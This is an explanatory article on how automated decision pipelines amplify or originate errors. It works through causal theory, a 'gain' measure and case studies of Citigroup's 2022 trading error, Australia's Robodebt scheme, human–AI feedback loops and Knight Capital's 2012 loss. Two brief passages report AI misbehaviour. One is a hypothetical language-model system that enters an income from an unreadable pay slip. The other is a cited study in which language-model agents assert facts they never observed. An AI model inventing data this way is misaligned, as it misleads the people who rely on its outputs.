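# Amplification and Origination of Error in Automated Decision Pipelines

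## What it means for automation to amplify or to originate an error

An automated decision pipeline is a series of steps that turns inputs into decisions or actions, with people carrying out some of the steps and software the rest. At a bank's loan desk, for example, an applicant fills in a form, a clerk checks it, a program scores it, and the bank sends a letter. Trading firms' order systems and customer-service agents built on large language models are also pipelines.

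An automated pipeline amplifies an error when a person misjudges something and the software repeats the misjudgment faster, or over more cases, than the person could have alone. It originates an error when the software produces a wrong decision that no person in the pipeline made or asked for. The difference matters when someone tries to repair the damage. A bank can stop an amplified error by finding the misjudgment and correcting it wherever the software has copied it, but it can't do this for an originated error because there is no such misjudgment to find.

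To say that automation amplifies or originates an error is to compare it with a process that people ran, or might have run, without it. *Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024), a paper on software that supports decisions in organisations, adopts a definition of automation that includes this comparison: a device or system that performs, wholly or partly, a function that a person used to perform or could conceivably perform.

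### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers have a settled vocabulary for the stages of a computer system going wrong. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so someone has to judge what the fault is.

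A hypothetical lender's program reads any point in a number as a decimal point. A clerk who learned abroad to separate thousands with a point enters a monthly income of three thousand four hundred as "3.400". The program's assumption about points is a fault, the stored income of 3.4 is an error, and the letter refusing a solvent applicant is a failure. The clerk's notation could also be considered the fault. Many errors never cause a failure. For example, if the program ignores income whenever an applicant has enough savings, the stored 3.4 doesn't affect the decision.

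In this scheme, the failure of one component acts as a fault for the next component that relies on it, a process called propagation. The definitions extend to systems that include people, so a clerk's wrong answer can enter a program just as a broken sensor's reading would. Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against what the system is for, because a written specification can itself be wrong. Amplified errors often involve such a specification. A program that faithfully applies a misread rule meets its specification on every file, but the lending service still fails.

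A fault can also lie dormant until some input or condition activates it. The psychologist James Reason had put a similar idea at the centre of accident research more than a decade earlier. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) contrasted front-line operators' slips, which have immediate effects, with designers' and managers' decisions, whose damage stays hidden until a local event triggers it. He called these hidden defects latent failures and compared them to pathogens in the body. Engineers would call them faults, so "latent fault" is the better name for a fault that has no effect until a later change activates it. The lender's assumption about decimal points could be harmless for years in an office where everyone writes numbers the same way, then cause applicants to be refused when a foreign branch opens. The trading firm Knight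 Capital's loss in August 2012 came from old code that a later change had activated.

### Two counterfactual questions

To tell amplification from origination, an investigator can ask two questions about what would have happened otherwise.

- The input question: if the human input had been right, would the failure still have happened?
- The process question: if the older process had been in use, would it have made the same wrong decision on a smaller scale?

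Two yes-or-no questions give four combinations, and amplification and origination account for only two of them.

| Failure even with the right human input? | Same wrong decision, on a smaller scale, under the older process? | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Amplification | A clerk misreads a lending rule, and software applies the misreading to every file |
| Yes | No | Origination | Software enters an income that appears in no document |
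| No | No | Joint failure | A clerk types "3.400"; a colleague would have understood it, but the program reads 3.4 |
| Yes | Yes | Overdetermined failure | A clerk misreads the rule, and a separate defect in the program refuses the same applicants |

A joint failure needs both the human slip and the automation, and there may be many such failures. Reason argued that accidents in well-defended systems come from several causes at once, each necessary and none sufficient, though his cases were disasters such as Chernobyl and the Zeebrugge ferry, where engineers had already built in layers of protection. In an overdetermined failure, either cause would have been enough alone, so the applicant is still refused if only one is fixed.

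These are working definitions for sorting incidents. The closest theory is that of actual causation, the study of whether one particular event caused another. Its simplest test is the "but for" test, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) opens with a case in which this test fails. Two fires advance on a house. Fire A arrives first and burns the house down, but fire B would have burned it down anyway. The test implies that fire A did not cause the damage, which almost nobody would accept.

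Their own definition has three conditions. The candidate cause and the effect must both have occurred. There must be some arrangement of the other circumstances under which the effect would change if the cause changed, and would still occur if the cause stayed the same. The cause must also contain nothing superfluous. For example, "lighting a match and sneezing" is not the cause of a fire, because lighting the match is enough.

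Halpern and Pearl give the example of two arsonists who each drop a match (M₁ and M₂) in a dry forest. In one version, either match is enough to start the fire F, so F = M₁ or M₂. In the other, the forest burns only if both men act, so F = M₁ and M₂. Each match passes the "but for" test when both are necessary, but neither does when either is enough. Each still counts as a cause under the fuller definition, because the fire would depend on it if the other match were unlit.

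The joint failure is like the forest that needs two matches to burn, and the overdetermined failure is like the forest that either of two matches could burn. Both questions therefore have to be asked together. Someone who asked only the input question about the overdetermined case would learn that the refusal would have gone out anyway, and might clear the clerk, even though the clerk's misreading was as much a cause as the defect. Calling a failure "amplification" does not clear the software either. The labels describe where the wrong decision came from, and the automation is still a cause of the size of the loss, which would have been smaller without it.

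The theory is still in dispute. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions by far the most influential accounts available but also counts dozens of papers that try to improve on them. Halpern revised the definition again, this time without Pearl, in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). The two questions are much cruder than any of these definitions, and a hard case may need the full theory.

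### Gain

For an amplified error it makes sense to ask how much the automation added. Gain is the harm a given mistake does with the automation, divided by the harm it would have done under the process that the automation replaced:

gain = harm with the automation ÷ harm under the older process

Suppose the invented lender caps an applicant's monthly debt payments at 40% of gross income. A clerk takes "gross income" to mean take-home pay, and so refuses some people who qualify. The clerk handles 20 files a day, and if the misreading changes the decision on one file in ten, the clerk wrongly refuses two people a day. The lender then asks the clerk to write the rule down for a program, which processes 20,000 files a day and wrongly refuses 2,000 people. If every wrong refusal does the same harm, the gain is 1,000. There would have been no wrong refusals if the clerk had read the rule correctly,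 and without the program the clerk would have continued to make two a day. The answers to both questions therefore indicate amplification.

The daily figure leaves out how long the error continues. Say a supervisor's review would have caught the clerk's error after 20 working days and 40 wrong refusals. If many complaints make the lender stop the program after two days, it has wrongly refused 4,000 people, and the gain is 100. If nobody checks the program for 200 days because everybody trusts it, the total is 400,000 and the gain is 10,000. Speed can therefore help the lender when it makes a mistake conspicuous. If the lender noticed within the first few minutes, the program would have caused fewer wrong refusals than the clerk, and by the definition it would not have amplified the error.

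Now suppose the lender buys a different system, in which a language model reads photographs of pay slips and fills in the application. One slip is too blurred to read, but the system enters a monthly income of 3,400 anyway, and the lender approves a loan that the applicant cannot repay. The rule is right, the staff followed it, and the applicant sent in a genuine slip. A clerk would have asked for a better photograph. The system originated this error, and gain has no meaning here because there is no human mistake whose effects one could compare.

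Joint failures are harder to classify. The clerk's "3.400" is a real slip, but it would have done no harm under the older process, so calculating the gain means dividing by zero. Other cases can approach that point by degrees. If a colleague rechecks every refusal by the misreading clerk and misses only one wrong refusal in a hundred, the older process lets through 0.02 wrong refusals a day, and the gain of the program that dropped this check rises from 1,000 to 100,000. If the colleague misses none, the older process never issues the wrong refusal, and the case is no longer amplification. The boundary between amplification and origination is therefore a matter of degree and depends on how good the old safeguards were.

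### Whether every machine error is a human error

An obvious objection is that every machine error is indirectly a human error, because people wrote the software, chose the data and decided to use the system. If so, automation never originates an error.

The objection has respectable support. In the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, natural faults occur only in hardware. A software flaw such as an unchecked memory buffer counts as a human-made fault, and so does a failure to act when action was needed. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations identified 387 root causes in 180 event reports from nuclear plants. Reason concluded from this analysis that people were behind at least 92% of them, although plant operators had initiated only about 8%. The other human causes were mostly in maintenance and in decisions made higher up the organisation.

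Meyer probably makes the best case for the objection as it applies to decision software. Somebody has to decide which task to automate, which years and regions of data to include, which outliers to discard, which algorithm to run, and how to present the output, and these choices change the results. Meyer cites a project in which 29 groups of analysts used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. About two-thirds of the groups found a significant effect and the rest did not. If another analyst would have reached a different answer from the same data, the answer depends partly on the analyst.

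All of this shows that people are among the causes of machine errors, but not that a person made the mistake that the machine then made. The misreading clerk was wrong about which applicants qualify. Nobody at the lender was wrong about the income on the blurred pay slip, because nobody had formed a belief about it. The developers left out an instruction to stop when a slip is unreadable, which is a fault in design. One rough way to separate the two cases is to imagine asking the person beforehand what should happen to the file. The clerk would give the wrong answer. The developer would correctly say that a file with an unreadable pay slip should be sent back, which the system then fails to do.

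Sometimes no person has made a mistake. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, observed that the decisions creating hidden weaknesses in a system may be mistaken "but they need not be". A choice that is sensible for one office can become a fault in another. In a 1960 passage reproduced in the LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that automatic programming techniques take away from designers and operators "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which a machine reaches its conclusions. It is also hard to call an output somebody's misjudgment when nobody could have followed the steps that led to it.

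Researchers already draw a similar distinction in practice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the vocabulary of fault, error and failure to language-model agents, which are models that work on a task by choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. The paper classifies each failed run by the kind of event that started the trouble. The categories include a brief that was defective from the start in a way the agent could not have known, an agent's assertion of a fact it never observed, and a wrong choice made on adequate information. This classification bears on the input question but leaves the process question open, since the records include no comparison with people doing the same work. In a pilot, the annotators, themselves instances of a language model, disagreed about these categories until Wang and colleagues gave them a decision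 tree.

The reply leaves some cases unsettled. If the developer had told the system to fill any missing income with the regional average, then the developer, asked beforehand about the blurred slip, would have said "use the average", which is a misjudgment about how to decide. The invented income would then be an amplified error, though the output on the file might be identical. The label depends on what somebody thought, and there may be no record of it. Choices about training data are harder to classify. An analyst who drops rural applicants from the data may have no opinion, right or wrong, about what should happen to any of them, and Meyer notes that analysts often make such choices without working out the consequences. Neither label fits these cases well. Whether the developer or the analyst should be legally responsible for the harm is a separate question.

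### Choosing the older process

The process question can be answered only by comparison with a single older process, but there are often several candidates. If each clerk handled 20 files a day, the lender would need 1,000 clerks to match the 20,000 files that its program handles. The size of the gain depends on the assumptions made about those clerks.

| Older process assumed | Wrong refusals per day | Gain of the program (2,000 per day) |
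|---|---|---|
| One clerk, who misreads the rule, handling 20 files | 2 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 clerks who each read the rule for themselves, one in 50 misreading it | 40 | 50 |
| 1,000 clerks who all learned the rule from the same mistaken memo | 2,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 clerks, with colleagues who catch every wrong refusal | 0 | None: a joint failure |

The program and its output are the same in every row. With the mistaken memo, the error had already reached its full size before the program was introduced, so the automation did not amplify it. In the case with a perfect second check, the automation removed the safeguard that had kept the mistake harmless.

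The definition of gain refers to the process that the automation actually replaced, and where records of that process survive, they should settle the matter. Often they cannot, because no person ever handled the same volume of work. A lender with one clerk would never have taken on 20,000 applications a day. Meyer points out that an algorithm can process thousands of credit applications in an hour, while a careful person needs several minutes for each, so the automation often creates the volume as well as handling it. The words "could conceivably perform" in the definition of automation matter in these cases, because the older process has to be imagined, and whoever imagines it has considerable influence over the verdict.

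Halpern and Pearl openly accept this kind of dependence. On their account, a causal claim is true or false only relative to a model, and two closely related models can give opposite answers. They regard this as a strength because it shifts the argument to which model better represents the world. Only what a model treats as a variable can be a cause, so if the model takes the oxygen in the air for granted, oxygen cannot have caused the fire. Similarly, an inquiry that examines what each clerk did but takes the program for granted can only find human error. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) conclude that judgments of actual causation are subjective, then ask what makes a model appropriate. An investigator can at least state which older process the comparison assumes and, where a rival assumption would change the answer, give that answer too.

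In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), Solove and Matsumi argue that machines decide in a fundamentally different way from people, so comparing the two is a matter of "apples and oranges, not rotten apples to fresh ones". Choosing a different baseline does not remove this doubt about the comparison. Automating a decision pushes it towards whatever the system can count, and that changes the decision. For example, an applicant might enclose a letter explaining that a year of missed payments followed a serious illness. A clerk might read the letter, give it too little weight and refuse the application. A program with no field for letters would also refuse it. The two wrong decisions have the same outcome but different grounds, so the answer to the process question depends on which of these is compared. Solove and Matsumi largely confine their argument to decisions about people, so it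 has less force for a program that routes share orders. It also does not affect the input question, which compares the pipeline only with itself.

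## How automation enlarges a mistake that people made

Automation can enlarge a human mistake by carrying it out before anyone has time to intervene, by applying it to cases that staff used to check one at a time, or by learning it from examples of people's judgments. A mistyped share order, a welfare debt scheme and a set of laboratory experiments illustrate these three mechanisms, and each provides enough data to estimate, at least roughly, how much automation enlarged the mistake.

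### Speed: the Citigroup order of 2 May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, Citigroup's London trading arm received a request to sell a large block of futures on a world share index. A trader tried to hedge part of the resulting risk by selling $58 million of European shares. The order-entry screen had one box for the dollar value of a basket of shares and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the second. Each unit was worth almost $7,700, so the instruction was to sell $444 billion of shares, more than 7,600 times what the trader intended.

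Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the order passed through the firm's systems.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Fixed limits on single orders cancel the largest | 58 | $248 billion |
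| The rest pass to the trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Trading system rejects some, for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Selling algorithm receives the remainder | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspend orders during the selling | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders still free to sell | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares sold before the trader cancels | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

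The selling algorithm splits each order into small pieces and releases them through the day, at the times when the shares usually trade. It had therefore sold less than 1% of the $189 billion when the trader cancelled, about 14 minutes after the selling began. The slow release limited the damage, but an index of European shares outside Britain still fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The firm lost $48 million.

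The trader checked the size of the order before sending it. One field on the screen normally shows the basket's value, which the software calculates by multiplying the number of units by the previous day's closing price. That morning the price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader looked only at this one.

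The Citigroup incident involved a machine error as well as a human one. The system's default price for the index was minus one, a figure that nobody at the bank believed. This latent fault caused harm when the price feed was missing and someone had entered a number in the wrong box.

A pop-up window then presented a list of 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them reported hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were soft warnings. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without scrolling down. The overridden warnings included one from a check meant for exactly this kind of mistake, a soft limit of $100 million on the value of the whole basket. That warning was at the bottom of the list, and because market data was missing, it said that the value could not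 be found instead of giving a total. The missing data had undermined two checks that might have looked independent.

One more window did show the total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". By then the trader had seen the expected number once and dismissed several hundred warnings, so another confirmation may have looked like a formality. For nine years the firm's New York desk had used a fixed limit on the value of a whole basket, which would have stopped the order, but nobody had extended it to London.

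Several teams were supposed to be monitoring the firm's trading. The team that monitors the firm's own orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the order went through. Within six seconds of the order's arrival, 284 alerts reported individual orders above $25 million. The covering desk didn't escalate them. As the market fell, the desk's staff phoned other desks and read newswires to find out why. A third team, whose system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, emailed the covering desk at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

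The PRA describes an earlier, smaller loss that happened in a similar way. In May 2018 the firm lost $2.7 million after the exchange rejected both halves of a paired order to buy and sell the same shares. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase but did not see the alert about the sale until the auction had closed. Their monitoring screen did not link the two orders or rank alerts by size.

The trader who made the 2022 mistake was the only person who stopped any of it. At 09:07, while checking a junior colleague's booking, the trader saw a large and growing short position where there should have been a long one, and after several attempts cancelled the order at 09:10:30. By then, software had blocked or suspended orders making up about 94% of the mistaken value.

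To estimate the gain, suppose ten dealers with telephones had handled the order, each selling $1 million of shares a minute, and the trader had noticed the mistake after the same 14 minutes. They would have sold $140 million, a tenth of what the algorithm sold. If losses rise in proportion to sales, the gain is 10. But heavy selling pushes prices down. If the price falls in proportion to the amount sold, the loss grows with the square of that amount, and the gain is 100.

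Both figures assume that the dealers would have started selling. Anyone who took a telephone order for $444 billion of European shares would almost certainly have asked whether the caller meant it. If so, the slip would have been harmless without the software, and the incident was a joint failure. A human dealer might have accepted an order for $580 million in place of $58 million, and that would be plain amplification. The FCA's general warning that speed and complexity can turn "otherwise manageable errors into significant events" fits this smaller kind of slip better.

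### Reach: Robodebt and the checks it removed

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system known as Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid in social security benefits and to demand the money back. Officials had mistakenly made it a rule to treat a person's annual income as evidence of what that person had earned in each fortnight.

Australian law sets these benefits by a person's actual income in each fortnight, so someone who earns nothing for a few weeks gets help in those weeks. The tax office holds figures that employers report for longer periods, often a whole year. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation into officials involved in the scheme, describes how the system spread the annual figure evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each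 one. The system then asked the person to explain any excess. If they did not, the department demanded repayment.

In an invented example, a student works from July to December for $2,000 a fortnight, then leaves the job to study and claims a benefit from January to June. The benefit is $500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200. (The real rates were more complicated.) The student truthfully reports earning nothing while on the benefit. The tax office records income of $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

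| January to June | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $100 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,200 |

The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the false debt to $5,720. Averaging understates the student's income from July to December, but this creates no matching credit because the student claimed nothing in those months.

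The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed departmental data for the Royal Commission that investigated the robodebt scheme. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* reports that almost nobody with earnings had completely stable earnings, and that many people received payments for only part of a year. Whiteford also wrote in Austaxpolicy that income averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

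The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), staff picked out about 20,000 files a year in which an overpayment looked most likely. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed payment records. Staff sometimes used averaging, but only in limited circumstances, and often after the person had agreed that it matched their real income.

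Robodebt still made the comparison but dropped most of the work that followed it. The department stopped asking employers for records and left recipients to disprove the figure, for periods going back up to five years, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. It deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to push people online. Some people who logged in confirmed the annual total, which was correct, without any warning that the system would then average it.

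Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so officials had reason to expect that averaging would decide most of the remaining cases. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

Without these checks, the system could also send far more notices, because an officer who reads files and telephones employers can handle only a limited number of cases. From September 2016 the system sent out 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the files staff had previously reviewed in a year.

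*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment approving a first settlement, records that the government unlawfully asserted debts totalling at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people (all amounts in this case are in Australian dollars). The government recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but the government admitted that averaging alone gave it no proper legal basis for claiming the money.

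The scheme affected 433,000 people over four years and four months, or roughly 100,000 a year. If the older reviews had relied on unchecked averaging in all of their 20,000 files a year, automation would have multiplied the number of people affected by only 5. If they had done so in one file in a hundred, they would have produced 200 such debts a year, and automation would have multiplied the number by 500. The larger volume accounts for a factor of 5 in both cases, and the rest depends on how well the officers' checks worked. The Royal Commission's description of those checks suggests a figure closer to 500 than to 5, though nobody seems to have counted how many bad debts got through them.

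Some of the debts came instead from errors that originated in the pipeline. The Royal Commission found that the online system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and that it could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. No official had decided to charge people on duplicated wages, and correcting the averaging rule would not have removed these errors.

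By January 2017, about four months after Robodebt's full launch, newspapers and social media were full of accounts of demonstrably wrong debts, and the department paused the system. The system resumed after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government agencies, concluded in April 2017 that it complied with the law. A tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the government maintained the scheme. It ended the averaging only after receiving advice from its own Solicitor-General in September 2019.

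"Mistake" may not be the right word for all of this. In 2021, Murphy saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. Later evidence makes it harder to believe that everyone involved made an honest mistake. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and the proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. Either way, the error began with people, who decided to treat an average as proof, and the software applied that decision as they intended.

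Evidence that the Royal Commission uncovered also reopened the settlement. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) approved $475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, plus $13.5 million in legal costs and up to $60 million for administration. This added to the $112 million settlement of 2021. About 125,000 people had registered, and the compensation averages about $3,500 each after the $35 million commission that the court awarded to the company that funded the case. In *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, Caulfield (2026) reported in August that the funder was appealing over its share. Claimants are due to receive their money before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

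In 2015, the government adopted Robodebt as part of a wider package that it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. The scheme cost the government more than $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

### Learning: how a model exaggerates a slight majority

In the Citigroup and Robodebt cases, a person gave the software an explicit instruction. A trained model can also enlarge a mistake that nobody stated, because it learns the pattern from examples of people's judgments. Glickman and Sharot measured this effect in experiments with 1,401 participants, published as *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024).

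In one experiment, 50 people saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. "More sad" was the correct answer for half the groups, but participants chose "more sad" about 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these answers, and the network chose "more sad" about 65% of the time. Measured as the distance from 50%, the bias grew from about 3 percentage points to about 15, making it about five times as large.

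A new group of people did the same task with the network's help. They gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. When the answers differed, people changed theirs about a third of the time. Their first answers, given before they saw the network's, also drifted several percentage points towards "more sad" over the session. People who saw another person's answers changed their own much less often, and their first answers did not show this drift. The difference came partly from the network's larger bias and partly from people's greater readiness to follow an answer they believed came from a machine.

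The experiments are better evidence that the loop exists than of how strong it would be in a workplace. Participants saw 12 faces for only half a second, which leaves people unusually unsure of their judgment, and nothing in the task depended on their being right. Someone assessing a loan or a scan has more time and more reason to resist the system's influence.

The network's exaggeration needs no flaw in the programming. Suppose that a third of the groups of faces are obviously happy, a third are obviously sad, and a third are ambiguous. People get the obvious ones right, and call the ambiguous ones sad 59% of the time. Their overall share of "sad" answers is

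⅓ × 100% + ⅓ × 59% + ⅓ × 0% = 53%.

A classifier that cannot tell one ambiguous group from another does best, by the usual measure of accuracy, if it gives the likelier answer every time. It calls all of them sad, and its overall share is

⅓ × 100% + ⅓ × 100% + ⅓ × 0% ≈ 67%.

If the classifier matched people's proportions by labeling a random 59% of the ambiguous groups "sad", it would agree with the human labels on those groups only about 52% of the time (0.59² + 0.41²). It agrees 59% of the time by always answering "sad", so training for accuracy rewards the exaggeration. The effect is largest when the evidence is weak and disappears when the evidence is clear, so a model could appear unbiased on clear cases and still be strongly biased on ambiguous ones.

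A model trained on photographs can exaggerate an imbalance in them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to describe who was doing what in a picture. The cook was a woman in about 67% of the training pictures of cooking. When the model described new pictures of cooking, it identified the cook as a woman about 84% of the time.

Choosing the more likely answer can also remove errors. If ten clerks each wrongly refuse a certain kind of qualified applicant three times in ten, with no consistent pattern, most of their decisions are still right. A classifier that learns from those decisions and always follows the majority would approve every such applicant. If the clerks wrongly refused seven in ten, the classifier would refuse them all, because it exaggerates whichever decision is more common in its examples.

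There is good evidence that algorithms sometimes make better decisions than the people they might replace. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on records of New York City defendants whom judges had released or jailed before trial. In simulations, ranking defendants by the algorithm's predictions could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, while also reducing racial disparities. The algorithm learned from what released defendants went on to do, so it was not limited to copying the judges' opinions of them. But the records can't show what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the results depend partly on statistical methods for estimating this.

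Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested an algorithm that chose which job applicants a company would interview. Its candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer than those human screeners chose. The improvement came largely from unconventional applicants, such as those without referrals or degrees from elite colleges. Cowgill attributes this to the human screeners' inconsistency. They had occasionally let such people through, which left evidence of how well those applicants performed. Had the screeners rejected them every time, the algorithm would have had no evidence to correct the prejudice and might have made it worse.

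Glickman and Sharot, who ran the experiments with faces, found a similar result in a different task. People who worked with an accurate algorithm to judge the movement of dots became more accurate in their own judgments. Learning from people can therefore either enlarge or reduce error. Much depends on what the training labels record, and on whether people's errors are scattered or all in the same direction.

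### Speed, harm and time

For a mistake that automation repeats at a steady rate, the total harm is a product of three quantities:

harm = decisions per minute × harm per decision × minutes until someone stops it

We can put the Citigroup order in these terms by treating each sale of $1 million of shares as a decision. For Robodebt, the natural unit is a person who the government said owed it money, and the easiest harm to count is the money it recovered.

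| Case | Decisions per minute | Harm per decision | Minutes until someone stopped it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup order | About 100 | US$34,000 | 14 | US$48 million |
| Robodebt | About 0.2 | A$1,700 | 2.3 million | A$751 million |
| Network judging faces | As many as its users request | 12 more "sad" answers per 100 than people gave | No natural end | No financial loss |

Citigroup lost about US$3.5 million a minute. Robodebt took in about A$330 a minute, counting nights and weekends, but it ran for so much longer that it took roughly ten times as much money in all, even allowing for the weaker Australian dollar. Knight Capital's runaway orders in 2012 lasted about three times as long as Citigroup's and cost the firm nearly ten times as much. The sums also understate the harm of Robodebt, which left some people without food and which Beach links to many documented deaths.

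The three quantities affect one another. A burst of selling lowers prices, which raises the harm of each further sale. A high rate can also lead people to stop the error sooner. Citigroup's position grew so fast that the trader recognised the problem within minutes of opening the risk screen. But a false debt that arrives in the post looks like one person's problem, and no one sees a pattern until many recipients compare their letters.

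A slight bias in a model's answers is even less likely to raise alarm, since no single answer need look wrong. Switching the model off may not end the harm, because in the experiments with faces, people's own first answers had shifted. Another network trained on those answers would start from a larger majority than the first one did.

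## The Knight Capital loss of August 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million by accidentally buying and selling shares for about 45 minutes. A program that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier made the trades. Citigroup's trader typed a wrong number and the Australian officials chose a wrong rule, but nobody at Knight told the software to make these trades. The customers' orders were correct, and the staff meant the software to fill them as placed.

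The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) is the most detailed public account of the loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, issued it fourteen months later as part of a settlement. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

### A router that lost count

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, received orders from other parts of the firm and sent them to the exchanges. A router often has to fill an order in pieces, because no single exchange has enough shares on offer at a good price. The incoming order is called the parent order, and the pieces the router sends out are called child orders.

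Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router sends child orders for 100 shares each. After every purchase, the router has to work out how many shares are left:

shares left to buy = shares in the parent order − shares bought so far

After ten purchases, no shares are left to buy and the router stops. But if nothing updates the number of shares bought, the router always calculates that 1,000 remain and keeps sending child orders until someone intervenes.

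An old function of Knight's router, called Power Peg, had a counter that did this job. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers, where other code could still start it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the router's sequence of steps so that another application could use it. The move disabled the counter for Power Peg, but Knight didn't notice because it did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

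In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders. The SEC had approved it on 3 July, and it was due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new code for the router and meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a marker that could be set to "yes" on an order. Once Power Peg was deleted, an order marked "yes" would go to the new code.

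On 27 July, Knight began installing the new code on the router's eight servers, a few at a time, but a technician did not copy it to one of them. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. Setting the flag to "yes" would now activate the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

### From 212 orders to four million trades

When the market opened at 9:30, the seven updated servers handled their orders properly. The eighth started Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid sequence for every flagged order it received. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the parent orders as complete but did not pass this information to the router.

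According to the SEC, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74 it was about $3.15 billion short, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
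|---|---|---|
| Trades per customer order | 4 million ÷ 212 | About 19,000 |
| Shares per customer order | 397 million ÷ 212 | About 1.9 million |
| Trades per second | 4 million ÷ 2,700 | About 1,500 |
| Loss per minute | $460 million ÷ 45 | About $10 million |
| Unwanted positions, compared with the $2 million limit on the account that held them | $6.65 billion ÷ $2 million | About 3,300 times the limit |

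*Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*, an early Bloomberg News report, cited two unnamed people who said the old software had multiplied trades by one thousand. The SEC's account includes no fixed multiplier. Power Peg had no stopping point, so the number of trades depended on how fast the router could send orders and how long it ran.

The positions were expensive partly because Knight's own trading moved the prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. The firm bought shares at prices its own buying had pushed up, then had to sell them after that buying had stopped. It lost about 7% of the value of the positions. Other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have, depending on whether they were buying or selling.

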